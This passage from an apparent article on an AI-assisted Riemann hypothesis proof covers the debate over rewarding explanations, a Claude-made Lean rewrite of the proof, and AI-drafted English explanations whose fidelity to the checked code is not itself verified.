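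Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call a proof and what to reward. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities credit a new and compelling "motivated explanation" as they have credited new proofs. Tao has likewise called for less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on explaining, refereeing and improving the proof.

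For the Riemann hypothesis, that work began within days. According to McBurnett, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines of Lean, roughly 1/58 of the original length, so much of the first version was evidently unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed several AI models in writing a 265-page explanation, and later a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Alpöge and Claude had solved the problem first, and the rewriting came afterwards. They might have taken longer or failed if they had insisted on a readable argument from the start, but nobody has tested this.

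These explanations translate the proof from Lean back into English, and an AI-written account could skip a difficulty or describe a step wrongly. Lean has checked the code, but not whether a 265-page English text describes the same argument. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University, who had Claude draft a 73-page version, deals with this by stating exactly which of its steps are still taken on trust.
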